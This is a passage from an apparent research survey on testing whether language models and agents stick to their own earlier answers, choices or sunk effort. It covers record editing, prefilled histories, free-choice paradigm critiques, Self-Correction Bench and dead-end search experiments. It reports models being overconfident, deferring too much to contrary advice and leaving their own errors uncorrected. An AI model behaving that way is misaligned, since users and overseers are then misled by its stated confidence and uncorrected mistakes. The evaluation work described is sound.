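Li and colleagues looked for individual answers that had led conversations astray. They had selected conversations with poor results, which could score higher on a replay even without an edit, so they compared edited replays with unedited ones for 40 conversations with one model. Replacing one answer at a time raised the average score by 8.5 points more than an unedited replay did (interval 2.7 to 15.4). Of the 219 replacements, 57 helped, 35 hurt and 127 made no difference. In a separate check, they took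 the replacement with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at temperature zero. Only 43 of the 60 stayed in the same category (helpful, harmful or neither) all three times.

### Prefilled errors and natural ones

Prefilling gives an evaluator the most control, because the invented past can contain anything, but the results may not apply to a past the model creates for itself. Models make most of their errors at difficult or ambiguous points, usually after reasoning that leads up to the error. When wrong answers are inserted at random, many land in easy places with no reasoning before them. A model may notice such errors more easily, or it may infer that a careless author wrote the record and continue in the same style. These problems may affect the artificial histories that Sinha and colleagues used to study self-conditioning.

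The effect of natural errors is hard to isolate because runs with more errors tend to be on harder tasks, where the agent would have made more errors later anyway.

Pakhomov and colleagues froze runs in which an agent had itself entered a wrong value. But on the grid-filling tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna made the errors, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued the runs, so no model was dealing with its own mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues cite one study in which handing a run to a different model made no difference.

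An evaluator can avoid the handover by sampling the model's next step many times from the same point. If the model recommends documents in 60 of 100 samples and tables in the other 40, the evaluator has two sets of histories, both written by the model. The two sets will differ in their reasoning as well as their recommendation, so comparing them measures the combined effect of both. The method also works only for decisions where the samples split, because if all 100 recommend documents, there is nothing to compare.

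### When the agent's own choices form the groups

Within a single frozen point, only chance determines which samples recommend documents, so the two groups start out alike. This isn't true when an evaluator pools runs from different tasks and sorts them by what the agent chose. Suppose a model picks documents 90% of the time in half of the tasks and 10% of the time in the other half. If someone asks it about each task twice, in separate conversations, its two answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), although neither could have influenced the other. An evaluator who expected 50% agreement would wrongly conclude that the first answer strongly influenced the second.

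In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen found a version of this error in fifty years of experiments using Brehm's free-choice paradigm, in which people rate items, choose between two of them, and rate them again. Researchers added the rise in the chosen item's rating to the fall in the rejected item's, and took a positive total, called the "spread", as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences.

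Suppose a group of people all rate a toaster and a lamp at 7 points, though each of them actually likes the toaster 1 point more. They then choose one of the two, and 75% choose the toaster. When they rate both items again, this time accurately, the toaster comes out 1 point ahead. The chosen item leads by 1 point for the 75% who chose the toaster and trails by 1 point for the 25% who chose the lamp. Its average lead is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 points. Its lead in the first ratings was zero, so choosing seems to have moved preferences by half a point even though nobody's preferences changed.

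As a control, another group rates the items twice before choosing. Their choice can't have affected ratings they had already given, but it reflects their existing preferences just as much as the first group's choice does. In the example, this group also shows a spread of 0.5, and subtracting that from the first group's spread leaves an effect of zero.

Chen and Risen tried this with art prints, asking participants to choose between the ones they had ranked 7th and 9th out of 15. The spread was 2.20 places for participants who chose before ranking the prints again and 1.75 for those who chose afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a second experiment, where participants knew they would receive the print they chose, the spreads were 1.94 and 0.94, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

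The error can also occur in a sequence of choices. In an experiment that Chen and Risen reanalyse, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they liked about equally, and then between the one they had rejected and a third. They picked the rejected sticker 37% of the time, which is close to what we would expect if the first choice had not changed their preferences. If a child prefers A to B, three orders of preference remain possible (ABC, ACB and CAB), and B beats C in only one of them, so the expected share is about a third. The 37% is therefore not evidence that rejecting the sticker made the children like it less. The same correction applies to an agent that turns down one design and later compares it with a new one.

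Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found that the false effect was large for close choices and barely visible for easy ones. The theory that people adjust their preferences to justify difficult choices predicts the same pattern, so finding it does not answer the criticism. Izuma and Murayama also pooled four experiments that avoided the error and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. The later, much larger analysis by Enisman and colleagues found an effect between the two, so the effect in people seems to be real but smaller than researchers had thought.

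When preferences are stable, the error can produce either a positive or a negative spread. Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the spread is always positive, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, constructed a model of a person who meets all the proof's assumptions and can still produce a negative spread. They also proved that the claim holds when the first ratings are equal, as in the example of the toaster and the lamp. In general, then, an evaluator has to measure the bias with a control group and can't assume its direction.

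Another solution, which needs no control group, is to fix the pair of items in advance instead of selecting it from the first ratings. *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) points out that the expected spread is then zero, because the two ratings are interchangeable draws from the same source and neither is more likely to favour the item that the person chooses.

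They also point out that, in all these designs, choosing may make people think harder about the two items, so that their second rating is more accurate even though their preferences haven't changed. In one of their simulations, this produced a false effect of 0.14 places in a design without a control group but only 0.01 with Chen and Risen's control. The problem could be worse for an agent, because a model often writes out a comparison before it chooses, and that comparison stays in the record. One remedy is to have every copy write the comparison and then let only some of them choose.

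*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) removed the link between preference and earlier choice by deciding at random whether participants would accept or reject a target lottery. The alternative was plainly worse when they were meant to accept the target and plainly better when they were meant to reject it, so nearly everyone could be expected to choose as planned. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Those who had earlier accepted the target picked it almost exactly as often as those who had rejected it.

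The design would be easy to use with agents. An evaluator could ask half of the copies to choose between a document database and the same database without backups, ask the other half to choose between that document database and the same one at a lower price, and then offer all of them a relational database. The two halves would still have seen different alternatives, and a database may look better after a comparison with a worse one. To check for that, the evaluator could show the same pairs to more copies without asking them to choose.

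## Testing whether a model sticks to its previous answers

An evaluator can ask a model the same question twice and vary only whether the second prompt includes the model's first answer. This is the smallest version of the record-editing method, with two short prompts, no tools and no environment to restore.

### Answers shown and hidden

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) runs this test with questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The wrong option is about 50% above or below the right one. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, gets roughly three quarters of them right.

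The second prompt repeats the question and either shows the model's first answer or replaces it with "xx". It also includes advice from another language model, described as trained on the same data and having an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it, or is replaced by "xx". The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of answer visibility, advice and stated accuracy.

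Averaged over all the advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Most of that gap comes from the trials with contrary advice, where Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer. The averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, which is the rate to expect from noise alone on this task.

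In the trials without advice, sticking to an answer does not reduce accuracy. The model sampled its first answer from nearly the same probabilities it would use for a second, so neither is more likely to be right. But seeing its first answer makes the model overconfident. Kumaran and colleagues computed confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two answer letters, rescaled to match its actual accuracy. When the answer was hidden, the average error in this confidence was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model could see its answer, but had no other new information, it was overconfident by 0.21.

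The researchers tested three explanations, one of which was that the model simply copies the visible letter. They switched to an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so its response still depended on the question. This rules out blind copying on easy questions, but copying could still explain part of the effect on hard ones, where the model has little else to base its answer on.

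Another possible explanation was that models rely more on text in the prompt than on facts stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put 400 city–latitude pairs in the prompt, so it contained both the answer and the facts needed to check it. The effect was about as large as before, with changes falling from 33.2% to 17.2%.

The effect disappeared only when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the best evidence so far for self-anchoring in the strict sense, but the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which the original prompt never said of Gemma's own answer. Gemma may therefore have been responding partly to that warning about reliability.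 A cleaner experiment would state the same accuracy whether it attributed the answer to Gemma or to the other model.

### Too stubborn and too easily swayed

The same experiment produced what looks like the opposite finding, that models give contrary advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues measured this against an ideal Bayesian observer. Let *p* be the model's initial confidence in its chosen option and *a* the adviser's stated accuracy. After contrary advice, confidence in the original option should be:

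*p*′ = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

If a model is 90% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 79% and it should keep its answer. A model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's initial confidence.

Gemma switched answers far too readily when its first answer was hidden. With an adviser who was right 60% of the time, it should have switched only when its confidence was below 0.60, but it still switched half the time at a confidence of 0.92. With an adviser who was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, it switched half the time at a confidence of 0.77. On average, contrary advice changed its confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount, and supporting advice by 1.1 times.

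These two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the prompt. Showing a model its first answer raises its confidence in that answer, and contrary advice lowers that confidence too much. After subtracting the increase from showing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues still found that contrary advice had twice the correct effect. The table shows how far each model's confidence in its first answer was above (+) or below (−) the Bayesian value.

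| Model | Drop in changes of mind when answer is visible | Visible answer, no advice | Hidden answer, contrary advice | Visible answer, contrary advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | not available | not available | not available |

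In the last column, Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfectly rational, but only because two large errors cancel. An evaluator who tested it only with a visible answer and contrary advice would miss both errors, and hiding its earlier answers to make it less stubborn would then make its confidence less accurate. GPT-4o gave up a visible answer 83.8% of the time when the adviser disagreed, almost as often as a hidden one (87.9%).

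Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential to others. But they note that ordinary sycophancy should also make models give too much weight to advice that agrees with them, and they didn't find this. The pattern extends beyond questions about latitude. A statistical model fitted to Gemma's answers on trivia questions, with separate terms for initial confidence, the visible answer and contrary advice, also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics.

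The models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier. Two other studies cover more models, though neither repeats the latitude test. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapted memory and evaluation tasks from human research for 19 models and found that they can judge options or recall their features in ways that favour their earlier choices. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested models including Gemma 4. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It was later shown the answer and asked whether to pass it on to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answer without extended reasoning, confidence reported on a labelled scale predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

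Kumaran's results suggest that when a model is asked how sure it is, its reply partly measures how willing it is to stand by its answer. This is a problem for running the latitude test on a model that returns only text, where asking is the obvious substitute for token probabilities. The reply would be affected by the same stubbornness the test is supposed to detect. Counting how often the model changes its mind avoids the problem but gives no Bayesian comparison.

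### How one answer shifts the next

Agents rarely face the same question twice in a row and more often go from one question to a related one. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how the answer to one question affects the answer to a related one in 22 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters. The questions cover 120 subjects, from chess to lawyers, with six yes-or-no questions about each. The model reads one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", followed by a one-word answer that Armstrong has placed in the model's own turn. It then answers a different question about the same subject, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Each conversation has two versions, which differ only in one token, the planted Yes or No.

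Armstrong scores the second answer by its log-odds, ℓ = log[*P*(Yes)/*P*(No)]. The coupling κ between question *q*₁ and question *q*₂ is the difference that the planted answer makes:

κ(*q*₁, *q*₂) = ℓ(*q*₂ | Yes to *q*₁) − ℓ(*q*₂ | No to *q*₁)

If the model answers yes to the second question 80% of the time after a planted Yes and 50% of the time after a planted No, the coupling is log 4 − log 1 ≈ 1.39. The coupling is positive when the second answer moves towards the first and negative when it moves away.

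The same coupling changes the probability of an answer more when the model is less certain. A shift of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 99% only to 99.6%. In about two thirds of the test pairs, the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) would have answered the second question with at least 99% confidence if asked it alone. The planted answer changed the probability of Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters.

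More surprisingly, in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so a Yes usually made the next Yes less likely. Some of this is reasonable, since someone who considers chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. A coupling therefore isn't by itself a bias.

Armstrong then looked for the source of the coupling inside the models. At every token, a model holds a long list of numbers, its internal state, and each layer adds to that list. Let *h*ₗ(Yes; *q*) be the state after layer *l* at the planted answer Yes to question *q*. The commitment direction is the difference between that state and the one for No:

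*d*_q(*l*) = *h*ₗ(Yes; *q*) − *h*ₗ(No; *q*)

The more closely the directions of two questions align, the more positive their coupling tends to be. For subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer, the rank correlation between alignment and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models. It fell but stayed positive (0.27 to 0.68) after controlling for how similar the questions were in wording and in the model states they produced before any answer.

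Averaging the directions over many questions gives a single shared direction *g*, which Armstrong scales to length one. The main experiment removes it by ablation, which sets the state's component along *g* to the average value *m* that it has in ordinary text:

*h* ← *h* − [(*h* · *g*) − *m*] *g*

Ablating *g* leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. After this edit, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Ablating a random direction in the instruction-tuned models left at least 75% of it, so general disruption to the model doesn't explain the result. The coupling therefore passes mostly through a single direction, even though it spans topics as different as chess, vegetables and the honesty of politicians.

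It is less clear what that direction represents. Applying the ablation to every token made Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, 15 times as high. Sparing the first token, which many models use as a default target for attention, kept the increase to at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. Even with the first token spared, two Qwen3 models reversed at least a third of their answers to standalone questions, where they had no earlier answer to be consistent with. Armstrong concludes that *g* carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no. "Commitment" may therefore be too specific a name for it. The experiment also has no condition in which the planted answer is attributed to someone else, so it can't show that the influence depends on the answer being the model's own.

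Models also differ in how their later computation responds to the direction. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, the ten most important heads carried all of the coupling, but at 70 to 72 billion parameters they carried only 28–40%. Training also changes the response. Armstrong pushed the state a fixed distance towards Yes along *g*. For Mistral-7B, this moved the answer towards No on none of the questions before instruction tuning and on 49% of them afterwards.

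Even the system prompt can reverse the effect. One Qwen3 model had positive couplings in 12% of pairs when prompted to answer as a randomly selected adult in a survey, and in 81% when prompted as a helpful assistant. Evaluators should therefore measure the coupling under the prompt the agent will use.

The survey prompt raises another problem because the model has to play an unknown adult, and an earlier answer is evidence about who that adult is. A respondent who says most lawyers are honest probably also thinks they are trustworthy, so a model that ignored its earlier answer would play the part badly. The assistant prompt is closer to an agent's situation, but Armstrong used it mainly as a check.

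The use of one-word answers also limits how well the study's results apply to agents. The planted answer is prefilled and comes with no reasons or hedges, whereas an agent's record usually contains a paragraph of argument with each choice. That argument could strengthen the earlier choice's influence or give the model something to check and reject. Armstrong also turned off extended reasoning, and some models might have reconsidered if it had been on.

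### The same mistake in a different place

Testing whether a model sticks to its earlier answer doesn't require a Bayesian benchmark when that answer is plainly wrong, because the model should correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the model's own output or in the user's message and records how often the model still reaches the right answer. In the simplest case, a user asks for 1 + 1, and the text "The answer is 3" appears either at the start of the model's reply or in the user's question. The benchmark has 286 of these simple items, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors added to the solutions, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models actually made.

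The score, which Tsui calls the blind spot, compares accuracy in the two positions:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model corrects 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own output, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its correction rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap, since the models could correct many of these errors when the user made them.

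Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The training examples probably explain why. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in collections of example answers used to train models. The typical example had none in the collections for ordinary models, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections, most of them not about mathematics, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

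This fits the explanation that the model is continuing text without a motive better than the explanation that it is attached to its past answers. In polished text, a reply usually ends after a confident wrong answer, so a model that has learned from such text stops there. Adding "Wait" makes stopping unlikely. Adding the word after correct answers would also be useful, because a model that revises everything it has written would score very well on a test containing only errors.

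Moving the error also changes its position. In one case the model is partway through its own turn, and in the other it is starting a reply to someone who has just said something false, which is a natural occasion for a correction. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate authorship from position and limits the claim to the error's role in the conversation. The even-number test by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that position matters a good deal, because Gemma replaced most wrong answers planted under its own name when asked for a final answer in a new message. The models and tasks differ, so this is only a hint, but asking again in a new turn may be a simple remedy.

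The size of the effect also depends on which errors are planted. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They could have corrected at least that share in their own answers but didn't. They may be unable to recognise the rest anywhere, so the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models overlook mistakes they could fix.

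### Essays and apparent choice

People who write an essay against their own view tend to move towards what they wrote, mostly when they feel they chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o for the same pattern. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four questions, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge of the world.

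In a first study with 150 runs, a favourable essay raised ratings by 2.2 standard deviations relative to the control, and a hostile one lowered them by 1.8. These effects are much larger than those in people.

In a second study, with 900 runs, Lehr and colleagues varied the request. In some runs they ordered the model to write the essay. In others they told it that it could freely choose a side, but added that they already had plenty of essays on one side and would find the other more useful. Because this hint steered the model, the design largely avoids the selection error in free-choice experiments. On a standardised scale, ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by 1.76 when the prompt gave an order and by 2.32 when it offered a choice, so about three quarters of the effect was present without any choice. To check whether the model had merely written better essays when it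 "chose", the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate them for quality and positivity. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the result.

Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), Lehr accepts that praise for Putin in a prompt should make later praise more likely, but argues that this doesn't explain why the effect grows when the model appears to have a choice.

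Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reply in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that a model has only its prompt to work from, so every effect of this kind is an effect of the prompt. Models often respond strongly to details that seem irrelevant to people, and the words offering a choice may be another such detail. The preprint of their letter adds an experiment in which the essay's stance shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written the essay.

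In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated the model as a person. They say they had described the model as mimicking human dissonance and had denied that this shows sentience. They also present new data that, in their view, refute the critics' experiment.

The critics are right that the data don't require a conclusion as strong as the model having a self. But "it is all in the prompt" doesn't explain the extra 0.56 either, since it would fit any result. The two sides are partly arguing about different comparisons. If essays by other authors shift the ratings as much as the model's own essays do, the shift that occurs without a choice isn't self-anchoring. But that wouldn't explain why offering a choice makes the shift larger.

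Authorship mattered for latitudes but, on the critics' evidence, not for essays. One possible reason is that an essay's arguments and tone can influence a reader whoever wrote it, while the letter "b" can influence a reader only through its source.

Editing the conversation record could settle much of the dispute about choice. An evaluator could take one finished essay and make two copies of the record, one in which the request orders the model to write the essay and one in which it offers a choice, then ask for the ratings in each. Because the essay would be identical in both copies, its content could not explain a difference in the ratings. Repeating the test with an essay credited to another author would show whether the offer of a choice matters only when the model is supposed to have written the essay itself.

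### When an earlier answer is evidence

An earlier answer deserves extra weight only if it contains information the model no longer has in another form, as in the example of the database documentation lost to compaction. Gemma's latitude answers contained almost no such information, because Gemma had produced them from the same question. Its confidence was already nearly correct without them, so the extra 0.21 was unjustified.

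Reasoning models are harder to judge because a first answer from o1-preview, for example, may come from a long calculation that the second prompt leaves out. That calculation is some reason to trust the first answer. But if the model can repeat it, the new result is equally trustworthy, and when the two disagree, neither is more likely to be right. Keeping the first answer is then harmless, as long as the model doesn't also become more confident in it or less responsive to input from others.

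An evaluator can test this by varying how reliable the earlier answer is. Suppose a question has two options, and the earlier answer is right with probability *r*, with errors independent of the model's current judgement. By Bayes' rule, seeing that answer should raise the log-odds of the option it names by log[*r*/(1 − *r*)], which is 0.2 for an answer with 55% reliability, 1.1 for 75% and 2.9 for 95%. The increase should be smaller if the earlier answer and the current judgement tend to be wrong on the same questions. A model that uses its past answers as evidence will roughly follow this curve, while one that defers to them will give about the same weight to a guess as to a careful judgement.

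The same test can also vary whether the earlier answer is labelled as the model's own or another model's. If the two sources are described as equally reliable and their errors are equally independent, the model should give the answer labelled as its own no more weight than the other. Any extra weight is self-anchoring that the evidence doesn't justify.

For the shop's agent, the evaluator could write two versions of the record. In one, the agent tried both kinds of database on a sample of real orders, then recommended a document database. In the other, it recommended the same database before opening the orders file. If the agent later defends the untested recommendation as firmly as the tested one, it is deferring to its earlier choice rather than to the evidence for it.

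## Testing whether past effort makes an agent continue

After the shop's agent has spent thirty steps on a document database, its record contains a lot of work as well as the original recommendation. That work could make the agent less likely to change course. Evaluators test for this either by describing an investment in a written scenario and asking a model whether to continue, or by giving an agent a failing task and watching what it does. Models mostly choose to stop in the written scenarios, but some carry on when given an actual failing task.

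### Investment scenarios

Barkett and colleagues ran their version of Staw's task on OpenAI's o4-mini, with 500 runs in each of four conditions. In half the runs, the model made the first investment itself, and in the other half it played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had made that investment. The model was then given good or bad results and divided $20 million between the company's two divisions.

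After bad results, the model gave an average of $4.65 million to the division it had chosen itself and $5.18 million to one that a predecessor had chosen. Staw found the opposite in people, who gave more to the division they had chosen themselves. After good results, the model's averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million, a difference that chance could explain. The allocation therefore depended much more on the results, which changed it by more than $9 million, than on who had made the first choice, which changed it by about half a million at most.

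An agent that takes money away from a division because it backed that division earlier is also making an error, but this experiment can't show that o4-mini did so. The predecessor's division was random, whereas the model picked its own after reading ten years of financial data. If the model usually picked the same division, the two groups differ in which division failed as well as in who chose it. Chen and Risen's criticism of the free-choice experiments applies here too. A fairer comparison would give each predecessor the division that the model had picked in a matching run. The prompts also differed between the groups, since only those for runs in which the model made the first choice included a statement that its job depended on sound judgement.

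The paper's other experiments don't compare a model's own choice with an inherited one. In one of them, two copies of the model discussed the investment, and escalation occurred in 99.2% of runs when they were equals but only 46.2% when one advised the other. These figures need checking because, for each group, the paper gives an average share of the money identical to the escalation rate. Those shares would make the overall average 73%, but the paper reports 49%.

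In the experiment with the most striking allocations, the model divided $50 million between two divisions and gave 69% to the weaker one. The prompt cast the model as a finance executive who had championed that division for over two decades. This character held stock options tied to the division, feared for their job and reputation, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The result can't be self-anchoring, because the model made only one decision and the earlier commitment belonged to the character in the prompt. The stock options also gave the character a forward-looking reason to support the division, since their value depended on its future performance. The experiment compared the allocation with an even split, so it doesn't show how much the character's history contributed. An evaluator could test this by changing only who had championed the division.

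*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) used a simpler design with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model read a business scenario with or without a sentence about past investment and decided whether to continue. The twelve conditions varied in whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the scenario was a textbook case or an invented one, and which personality, if any, the model had to adopt. In nine conditions, the sentence about past investment made no difference to how often the model continued. In the other three, the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with the roughly 35 points that Bose takes to be the effect in humans.

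That human figure summarizes a varied literature, and *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) lists four studies that found no sunk-cost effect in people. The contrast is still large. gpt-oss-120B does sometimes imitate famous experiments, so a general failure to do so doesn't explain the contrast. Naming the conformity experiment raised its rate of agreeing with an obviously wrong majority from 0% to 83.3%, but naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect.

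The test is too easy because Bose's scenarios state outright that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. The model only has to read this and ignore one irrelevant sentence. It almost never chose to continue, so the sentence would have had to influence it strongly to change any decisions.

### An effect that choices don't show

Probabilities can reveal an influence even when every answer is the same. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. Using a task from Arkes and Blumer and an adapted version, they asked Jev whether to invest in an unattractive project, with and without earlier spending. Jev declined in all 2,000 responses.

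Earlier spending did, however, raise its average probability of investing. In the original task, the probability rose from 1.0% to 5.9% or 7.1%, depending on the order of the answers. In the adapted version, it rose from zero to just over 9%.

A rise from 1.0% to 7.1% is a shift of about 2 in log-odds. In an evenly balanced decision, the same shift would raise the probability of investing from 50% to 88%. The study included no such decision, so the 88% is only an illustration, but an influence that looks small when the answer is obvious could have a larger effect on closer decisions. An evaluator looking for sunk-cost effects should therefore include decisions where the model is close to undecided before anyone mentions past spending.

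Larger collections of scenarios give mixed results. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 tests from management decisions for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* and reported evidence of all 30 biases they studied in at least some of 20 models. According to *CogBias* (2026), they found that models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions sunk costs, even when the expected value favours stopping. Malberg and colleagues' score is better at detecting a bias than at measuring its size. It divides the difference between two answers by the larger of their distances from a reference point, so moving from one step away to two counts as much as moving from three to six.

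Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2024), in *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making*, report that Google's Gemma 2 handled the sunk-cost fallacy well. Bose cites a study of eight models in which the effect was weak or negligible. Imperatrice and colleagues cite one study that found little sensitivity to sunk costs and another in which even the direction of the effect varied between models and conditions. Because the results depend so much on the model and the wording, a single scenario is weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

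### Ten searches down a dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what agents do after unproductive work. They built 200 small fictional worlds, each with a question and about two dozen short documents. An agent could search the documents by keyword or read one in full. It could make up to 12 such calls before it had to answer.

One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The documents that lead to the answer show that the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, which Dagny Hollman led, and that Hollman later founded Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain of documents, irrelevant to the answer, leads from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to a company called Meridian Analytics.

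Each agent started with one of three histories:

- **No history.** The agent received only the question.
- **Neutral history.** The record contained ten searches about unrelated people and organisations in the same world.
- **Dead-end history.** The record contained ten searches along the useless chain, starting with the organising committee.

Xiao and Yu wrote these searches themselves and presented them as the agent's own, with the results the search tool would really have returned. The two ten-step histories had the same structure and differed in length by no more than 5%. In both cases, the user then told the agent to continue where it had left off and answer the question. The agent still had all 12 calls available.

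The agent counted as switching if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain. Let *p*₀, *p*_N and *p*_D be the switching rates with no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history. The total drop then splits into two parts:

*p*₀ − *p*_D = (*p*₀ − *p*_N) + (*p*_N − *p*_D)

The first bracket is the effect of having ten irrelevant steps in the context, and the second is the further effect of those steps being about the dead end.

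Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Of the total drop of 76.5 points, 13 come from context load and 63.5 from the dead-end content. Comparing only the no-history and dead-end conditions would have overstated the effect of the dead end by 13 points.

The next table gives the results for all nine models that received the three histories. The last column comes from a separate test of attribution. It is the switching rate when the prompt attributed the work to another assistant minus the rate when it attributed the same work to the model, so a positive number would mean that the model switched less often when the work was presented as its own.

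| Model | Drop from context load | Further drop from dead-end content | Difference by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 13.0 points | 63.5 points | −8.0 points |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 17.4 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 3.6 | +2.0 |
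| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Qwen3-Next is an outlier. Seven of the other models showed a detectable effect of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, so they still reached the productive documents in 83% to 96% of runs. MiniMax M2.5 showed no detectable effect. Claude Fable 5 is missing because its safety layer blocks invented tool histories, which is a practical obstacle for anyone who wants to use prefilled records.

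For the models that did get stuck, the influence was a fault. The dead-end history gave them more information than the neutral one by showing that a route had led nowhere, which should have encouraged them to try another. The switching measure doesn't show exactly what went wrong, because an agent that kept searching along the dead end and one that gave up at once and guessed would both count as not switching.

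### Whether this is a sunk-cost effect

Xiao and Yu present this as a test of sunk cost, but both histories used ten searches, so the difference between them must come from where the effort went rather than how much there was. Effort on a particular route may make the agent unwilling to leave it, as sunk cost would predict, but the result fits equally well with a model that reads ten queries about an organising committee and writes an eleventh. Qwen3-Next already showed a large drop after only two dead-end steps, which counts somewhat against sunk cost because two steps take little effort.

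The attribution test was meant to show whether agents continue in order to justify their own work. If they do, they should abandon another assistant's dead end more readily than their own. No model showed a detectable difference, and for eight of the ten tested the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about five points. Qwen3-Next's estimate of −8 points means less switching after another assistant's work, the opposite of what self-justification would produce, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Attribution did matter in the latitude test.

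This evidence against a role for ownership is weaker than it looks, because Xiao and Yu changed the format of the history for the attribution test. They replaced the ten tool calls in the agent's own turns with a user message that summarized each step in one line, introduced either as the agent's own work so far or as notes from a previous assistant. For Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated difference between the two labels was exactly zero, with an interval from −1.9 to 1.9. The comparison between no history and the neutral history gave the same numbers, and every run switched there. Probably every run switched here too, whichever label the summary had. If so, the summaries did not keep these models from switching, and there was no effect for the label to strengthen or weaken.

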